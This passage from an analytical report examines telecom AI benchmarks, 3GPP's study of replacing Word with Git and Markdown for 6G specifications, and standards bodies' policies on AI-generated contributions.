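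Even a perfect comparison would cover only what companies have written. The four companies that wanted AI kept outside the 6G core in February 2026 had changed their position by May. A model given their February papers would have described that position correctly but had little basis for predicting what they would accept in May. Delegates learn what companies will accept from conversations and knowledge of what each company sells. Staron and colleagues tested whether a model could help prepare a discussion, not whether it could lead one, and the other experiments did not involve negotiation.

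### What telecom benchmarks measure

Operators choosing a model for this kind of work can consult the GSMA's public leaderboard. Operators submit uses they care about, and a team of industry volunteers turns them into tests, according to GSMA's *Addressing the AI Accuracy Gap*. The GSMA then runs the tests on general and specialised models and publishes the scores. Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University announces new telecom AI model benchmarks* reported that fifteen operators took part in the second round in 2025.

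Powell, in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*, lists five tests from that round:

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| TeleQnA | Multiple-choice questions from standards and other technical sources |
| 3GPP-TSG | Identify which working group is responsible for an excerpt from a 3GPP document |
| TeleLogs | Find the cause of a fault in 5G network data |
| TeleMath | Solve engineering calculations |
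| TeleYAML | Turn a request in plain language into a valid network configuration |

Only TeleQnA and 3GPP-TSG are mainly about standards documents. 3GPP-TSG tests whether a model can identify which group wrote a passage. This is useful for sorting documents, but a model could do it from the vocabulary without understanding what the passage requires. TeleYAML is closer to what an AI agent in the 6G core would have to do with a user's request, and the best models scored under 30 on it in 2025.

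#### How the questions are made

Writing thousands of questions by hand would be expensive, so researchers often have models write them. Kumar and colleagues used three models to build 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Release 17. The first discards passages that contain too little information or too many references, the second writes questions, and the third checks them, sending each back up to three times. The filtering produces clear questions, but it removes many of the passages that an engineer would most want help with. The researchers partly make up for this with another 2,000 questions that require linked clauses from more than one document.

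#### The scores

A buyer who compares models only on TeleQnA, a multiple-choice test, can miss large differences in their scores on other telecom benchmarks. In the January 2026 data from GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*, two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored 78.2 and 78.3 on TeleQnA but 51 and 25 on 3GPP-TSG.

3GPP-TSG has only 100 items, so its scores are imprecise. The standard error on Claude Haiku's 51 is 5 points, so its true score is probably between 41 and 61. The gap between the two models is large enough to be real, but a ten-point gap between models in the middle of the scale could easily be chance.

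Scores have risen a lot since then. TelecomGPT-R1, an open model from Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, averaged 89.6 per cent in June 2026, a record at the time, according to Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026). AT&T's open model OTel 2.0 has also led the table this year, and when it did, developers had adapted all of the top three models to telecoms, according to Powell's *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*. The GSMA still publishes a warning that general models get 30 to 40 per cent of answers wrong on specific technical topics, but the models it names, such as GPT-4, are old.

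Two GSMA staff members differ slightly on how much the leading general models have improved. Louis Powell, the GSMA's director of AI technologies, said in Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers* that they were not getting much better at parsing 3GPP standards. Naresh Chouhan said in September 2026 that they had improved but still did not perform well in telecom settings, according to Pearce (2026) in *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge*. The GSMA promotes open telecom models as the alternative, so it has an interest in general models being seen as weak in this field.

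The leaderboard may exaggerate the advantage of specialised models over general ones. The 2025 round tested models rather than agents, but an engineer would normally let a model search the specifications. In the multiple-choice test by Ghosh and colleagues, simple retrieval raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67 to 82 per cent, and the full TelcoAI system raised it to 93 per cent. A general model with good search may therefore do as well on standards questions as a specialised model working from memory. An operator could check by testing both on its own questions.

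#### Open Telco AI and the letter with the ITU

In March 2026, the GSMA expanded the benchmarks into a wider programme, Open Telco AI. It offers open models, training data and computing power, and tracks progress with a combined score called the Telco Capability Index. The leaderboard covered seven tests by then, but the GSMA's announcement does not list them (GSMA, 2026). Eighteen operators had joined the programme by September, according to Pearce.

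De Looper reported that the non-binding letter of intent the GSMA signed with the ITU in November is built around this programme. The letter could lead to official status for the benchmarks. If ITU-T turned one of the tests into a Recommendation, operators would not have to use it, but they could cite it in tenders, and suppliers would then have to report a score. Flaws in the tests would then matter more. The letter has no funding or timeline and commits neither side to any of this, and the telecom industry's record gives some reason for doubt. Johan Ottosson of the network operator Arelion said in RCR Wireless News' *GSMA launches Open Telco AI initiative for telco-grade AI at MWC 2026* (2026) that earlier federations of this kind had fallen apart.

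### How the objections hold up

The experiments support the concern that models make errors in normative wording, where one word decides whether a product conforms. A training example seems to have reversed a correction, the five models invented transitions, and TelcoAI still produced some unsupported statements. None of the main scores measures whether a model preserves the difference between "shall" and "should". Until one does, it is reasonable to use models to find and explain clauses, but risky to copy their wording into a specification without a line-by-line review.

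3GPP publishes its members' contributions, including those it rejects, so a model trained on public documents may have learned a rejected proposal alongside the approved rule. Search systems that filter by specification and Release reduce this risk because they draw the answer from a known version.

Test scores can also be inflated if a model has trained on the public documents used in the test. The training data for OTel 2.0 includes text from seven standards bodies, including 3GPP, and the 3GPP-TSG test consists of excerpts from 3GPP documents. Powell does not say whether AT&T removed those excerpts from its training data. Dong and colleagues did remove test material from theirs, but they could not control what OpenAI used to train o3-mini, which may have included their test cases, all from Release 17 or earlier.

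Some evidence suggests that models do not simply remember the answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the state machines without supplying the text, the F1 score was only 14.9 per cent. Memory is probably more useful for a short multiple-choice question than for a complete protocol. The cleanest test would use change requests that 3GPP approved after a model's training data ended. Researchers could give the model the uncorrected specification, count how many of the later corrections it anticipated, and ask 3GPP delegates to assess its other suggestions. The delegates' assessments would also provide the missing rate of false alarms.

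The evaluations are weak in some respects, but their comparisons between systems are more trustworthy than their absolute scores. Language models judged most of the answers, the expert question sets were small, and Dong and colleagues could not set a human baseline because their 200 cases covered 74 specifications. Even so, a biased judge would not easily explain why o3-mini found 128 faults and GPT-4o found 29, since the same judge scored both.

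The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025. Current models would probably find more faults and extract state machines more accurately, so the scores are a poor guide to AI's current limits. People would still need to check the suggestions of better models, because a working group has to be able to defend a change to members who oppose it.

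## Rules and formats for standards work done with AI

A language model has to work from 3GPP's specifications as delegates write them, in Microsoft Word. In June 2025 3GPP approved a study, TR 21.802, of whether to keep that format for 6G. According to Ericsson, CATT and CMCC's *6G Spec Modernization discussion*, the study aims to assess the current methods, consider other formats, and consider storing specifications in Git, which software developers use to record and combine changes. Other standards bodies have begun to write rules for text that members produce with AI.

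### What is wrong with the files

3GPP's *Study on modernization of specification format and procedures for 6G* (draft, August 2025) lists 15 shortcomings of the current method. One is that access to specifications is "very cumbersome" for automated text tools. A Word file is a compressed bundle that mixes text with binary objects such as drawings, so a tool has to unpack and clean it first, often with human help. Converting it to plain text loses some of the content.

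Inconsistent formatting makes this worse. An author can format a heading by hand, with bold and larger text, instead of using Word's built-in heading style. Readers notice no difference, but a program that looks for the heading style misses the line. This matters for AI because search tools such as TelcoAI work better when they split specifications at section headings. However, nobody appears to have measured how much better a model answers from clean text than from converted Word files.

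Other problems affect people as much as software. A specification of several hundred pages can take minutes to open, or crash Word. A reference to another specification can't link to the right clause, because 3GPP stores its files in zip archives. CT1, one of the protocol groups, keeps each machine-readable interface definition in three places: an annex of the Word file, a separate file and a Git server. The three copies must be identical.

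Eight companies wrote the paper behind the list, Nokia and others' *Pseudo-CR on Shortcomings, Pain Points and Potential Improvements to 3GPP Specification Format* (2025). They include Nokia, Ericsson and Apple, as well as Huawei, ZTE and Xiaomi, which back a rival design for AI in the 6G core. Despite that disagreement, the companies evidently agree about Word's faults, but agreeing on a replacement has been harder.

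### What delegates would lose

The draft also lists 23 benefits of the current tools. The most important for reaching consensus is editing on a shared screen. When companies object to a sentence in a meeting, the chair or another delegate changes it on the screen, and everyone sees the text, tables and figures as they will appear in print. Delegates also know the tools well, can work offline and can paste a proposed change into a discussion paper without losing its formatting.

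In a 2022 survey, about 610 people, 91 per cent of them delegates, rated a long list of needs. The "must have" needs included working offline, seeing the text in its final form while editing, checking spelling, and recording who made each change and when. Not having to install new software was a low priority. Delegates therefore seem to depend more on particular features of Word, which another tool could offer, than on Word itself.

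In the survey, 72 per cent of respondents gave a positive rating to automatic help with producing the next version of a specification. Only the rapporteurs and secretaries, who do that work, rated it a "must have". The survey offers little evidence about readers outside the meetings, since only 39 respondents were engineers who build products from the specifications. It was also conducted before most delegates had experience with chatbots.

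### One change request by two methods

Suppose a specification tells a phone to wait ten seconds before it repeats a rejected request. Company A proposes changing the wait to twenty seconds, and Company B proposes changing the same sentence to exempt emergency calls.

*6G Specification Modernization* (Baker, Fevold and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from Nokia with contributors from Ericsson, compares today's procedure with one that uses Git and Markdown. Markdown is plain text with simple marks for formatting, such as a # before a heading.

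| Stage | Today | With Git and Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | The delegate downloads the specification and copies out the clause | The delegate downloads the specification with its full history |
| Editing | She reserves a document number, fills in the template's cover sheet, pastes in the clause and edits it with tracked changes | She edits the clause in place and saves the change with a description |
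| Submitting | She uploads the Word file | She uploads the change, reserves a number and submits a Word version that software has generated |
| After approval | The secretariat copies the change into the specification by hand | Software merges the approved change |

The working group's discussion could stay much the same, and the main difference comes when 3GPP combines the two requests. Today, after the plenary approves both, a secretariat officer has two versions of the sentence, each based on the old text. If she pastes in A's version and then B's, the emergency exemption survives but the wait goes back to ten seconds. The draft study reports that merging several changes to one section sometimes removes text by mistake. The new version also comes out after the plenary, sometimes just before the deadline for the next working group meeting, so delegates may write their next requests against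 old text.

With Git, each company works on its own branch, a parallel copy of the specification. Nokia's *Pseudo-CR on Git as a new version control system for 3GPP specifications* (2025) describes how 3GPP would merge two branches into the next version. Git would detect when both branches had changed the same line. Baker and colleagues propose that it do so before approval, so that the companies can agree on one sentence. The plenary would then approve a commit, a saved change with a unique identifier. The approved and published texts would be the same because nobody would copy anything afterwards.

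Git compares lines of text without interpreting them. Suppose another clause requires the phone to give up after fifteen seconds. With A's change, the phone would give up before it was allowed to try again. Git would merge the change without a warning because nobody had edited the other clause. A language model might notice the contradiction, but it might also report many that don't exist. Git can raise false alarms too, because a Markdown paragraph often occupies a single line, so Git can report a conflict between two compatible edits to a long paragraph. Baker and colleagues left open how finely the software should check.

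Two 3GPP groups already use Git for code-like material, which has a strict syntax that a program can check. The subgroup on lawful interception gives each change request its own Git branch for message definitions, and the delegate copies the commit's identifier onto the cover sheet. SA5, the management group, runs automatic checks on every upload and can generate the Word text for the change request.

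Ordinary text, tables and figures are harder. Nokia's *pCR on Proposal for new format for 3GPP specifications* (2025) argues for Markdown but acknowledges that tables with merged cells are "extremely difficult for a person to write or modify" in it, and it had no solution for architecture drawings that delegates need to edit. Delegates now change tables and drawings together on a screen, so moving everything to Markdown could make it harder to reach agreement, even if merging changes became easier. A good editor that displays the finished page would remove much of the difficulty, and Nokia's paper treats that display as essential.

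### What 3GPP has decided

According to 3G4G, by March 2026 the study was also considering OpenDocument, AsciiDoc, LaTeX and a restricted form of Word, but had not recommended any of them. Some proposals would let several formats coexist, with one as the authoritative source.

*The new work* reports that the SA plenary received eleven documents on the subject in June 2026. Qualcomm argued for Markdown and Git. Ericsson and Nokia demonstrated 3GPP Forge, the Git server that 3GPP has used instead of ETSI's since 2021. The plenary noted both papers and the study's draft report, and endorsed the chair's guidance. The guidance continues a trial of keeping message definitions, which are written in the formal notation ASN.1, separate from the Word text. It also encourages companies to demonstrate Forge on specifications such as TS 38.331, which covers control messages between phones and base stations.

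Nokia had converted all of TS 38.331 to Markdown by March 2025, so another demonstration may add little unless delegates use it for real change requests. The plenary postponed a proposal to adapt the change request procedure to Forge, and the draft report gives no reason.

It is unclear whether the September 2026 plenaries went any further. Baker and colleagues called 6G a "once-in-a-decade opportunity for a clean start", but the opportunity is shrinking. Once working groups have written hundreds of pages of Release 21 in Word, 3GPP will have to convert them midway or wait for a later Release. The ASN.1 trial is still a sensible choice, because message definitions gain most from automatic checks and delegates rarely need them to look like a printed page. 3GPP could extend it to tables of numbers without touching the procedures that delegates argue over sentence by sentence.

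### Rules on text written with AI

A standards body has to decide whether members may submit AI-written text, what they may put into an AI tool, who owns the result and who is responsible for mistakes. Existing policies differ most on the first question.

ESTA, which writes standards for stage lighting and other entertainment equipment, has the strictest policy. It appears to bar members from using AI to develop ideas or text for a draft standard, to form an opinion in a public review or to justify a vote. In earlier guidance, ISO, the international body for general standards, told its committees not to use text or images from generative AI in any ISO content.

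ISO has since issued joint guidance with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, which the two bodies say is meant to raise awareness and promote responsible use of AI. Version 2.0 came out in June 2026 and describes acceptable uses for tools that individuals choose, tools that a national member licenses and tools that ISO or IEC licenses (ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026)). Listing acceptable uses suggests a softer approach than banning all generated text. ISO now presents AI as a way to make committees more efficient and creative.

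#### Confidentiality and copyright

Bluetooth SIG's *AI guidance policy*, from the industry group behind Bluetooth, tells members not to upload confidential, proprietary or unpublished documents to AI tools, especially those that run on outside servers. ISO's earlier guidance prohibited entering personal data, confidential information or ISO's copyrighted works into free, public or unlicensed tools. ISO sells its standards, so it has a commercial reason for this rule as well as a legal one. IEC (2024) also asked experts to follow standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, when they store or transfer data.

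3GPP has less to keep secret, because it publishes its members' contributions and its specifications are free to download. A delegate who asks a chatbot to summarise a rival's paper reveals only what the public can already read. The delegate could still reveal their own company's negotiating position, but protecting that is mainly the company's concern. Copyright is less settled. The notice in 3GPP's documents forbids reproducing any part without written permission, but researchers and companies have already trained models on thousands of the documents.

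#### Patents

The Wireless Innovation Forum is an industry group that works on sharing radio spectrum. Its *Policy On Notification Concerning AI Generated Content* (2023) requires the chair to remind participants at each technical meeting, after the reminder about patents, that the Forum's intellectual property policy also covers contributions containing AI-generated content. This keeps members from arguing that the policy doesn't apply to text that no person wrote. Members don't have to disclose that they used AI.

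The reminder doesn't establish whether the member had the right to submit the text. A model may reproduce a passage from someone else's document or suggest a method that another company has patented. If that company isn't a member, it has made no promise to license its patent on fair terms. An engineer can also propose an idea that someone else has patented, but she can usually explain where she got it.

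#### Responsibility and disclosure

Bluetooth SIG expects members to check AI output for accuracy. The 2026 ISO and IEC guidance includes accountability and transparency among its principles and sets out separate roles for committee officers and experts. ESTA describes compliance with its policy as "inherently trust-based". When it suspects AI use, it asks for a disclosure and an explanation, and also uses detection software. Such software sometimes flags human-written text, and may do so often with standards because they repeat prescribed phrases.

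It is unclear whether 3GPP has its own rule on AI-written contributions. The draft study sets 43 requirements for new formats and tools, and none mentions AI-generated text or its disclosure. The closest requirements say that a change request should show at least the company behind each change, and that tools should record decisions and the reasons for them. ETSI, on whose patent policy 3GPP partly relies, revised its directives in September 2026. The changes it lists cover misconduct reports, shorter voting procedures and its industry groups, but not AI (ETSI (2026)).

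3GPP's procedure already handles responsibility fairly well, because each member submits contributions in its own name and has to defend them in the meeting. Compulsory disclosure of AI use would add little once most delegates use AI for at least some of their drafting, and a ban would be impossible to enforce. A more useful rule would require a named delegate to have checked the proposed text against the current specification and to be able to explain it. 3GPP could add a statement to that effect to the existing cover sheet for change requests.

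### Effects on who takes part

AI tools could make it easier to participate in standards work. A small company with one delegate can't read everything that several working groups produce, but it could ask a model which proposals affect its product. The draft study notes that many delegates are not native English speakers and find spelling and grammar checks helpful. A language model could do more, such as turning an engineer's rough notes in Korean into a change request in standard 3GPP wording.

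The evidence for this is indirect. The survey shows that delegates rely on help with language, and Ghosh and colleagues' tests of TelcoAI show that a model can answer questions from the specifications. Neither study measured whether small firms or non-native speakers submitted more proposals or had more of them accepted. Even with a well-written proposal, a firm still needs to send a delegate to meetings and pay for travel.

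The same tools could also produce more contributions than anyone can read. In an invented example, 50 companies each submit 10 papers to a meeting, and a delegate spends six minutes on each paper. Reading them all takes 50 hours, more than a working week. If AI doubles the number of papers, reading them takes 100 hours. The delegate will probably ask a model for summaries, which may leave out the exact wording in dispute.

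There is no published evidence yet that AI has increased the number of contributions to 3GPP. Dong and colleagues warned of such an increase but did not observe one. Better software would solve only part of the problem. The draft study asks for a tool that can collect thousands of comments a day from hundreds of reviewers, which would keep the comments in order, but people would still have to read them. A limit on papers per company would help more, and some 3GPP working groups already set one. It would also favour small members, because a large company could no longer gain attention by submitting more papers.

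Extra contributions could affect consensus, even though they don't bring extra votes, because consensus depends on whether opposition is "sustained". A company that can produce a detailed objection in minutes can keep opposing a proposal at meeting after meeting with little effort. The chair would then have to judge whether an objection reflects a real engineering concern, and the quality of the writing would no longer be much of a guide.

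Large companies may gain the most from using AI in standards work. Anyone can train a model on 3GPP's public documents, but a company with 20 years of internal notes can also train one on why its past proposals failed. The TelcoAI tests partly support this concern, since better search gave fuller answers with the same language model, but the effect on negotiations is untested.

The draft study requires official tools to be available everywhere at reasonable cost, so 3GPP would have difficulty building its procedures around a commercial model that its Chinese members could not use. The requirement doesn't cover the private tools that companies use to prepare. 3GPP could narrow the gap between companies by offering every member a search tool for 3GPP specifications and contributions. Publishing these documents in a clean format would also help, because a small firm could then use an ordinary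 model without first building software to unpack Word files.

Researchers could measure some of these effects now. 3GPP's document lists name the companies behind each contribution and record its outcome. Comparing meetings from before 2023 with recent ones would show whether the number of contributions has grown, whether more small companies submit them and whether those companies' contributions succeed more often. The lists do not show which contributions AI helped to write, so researchers could not tell from them whether a change was due to AI or to something else, such as the start of work on 6G.
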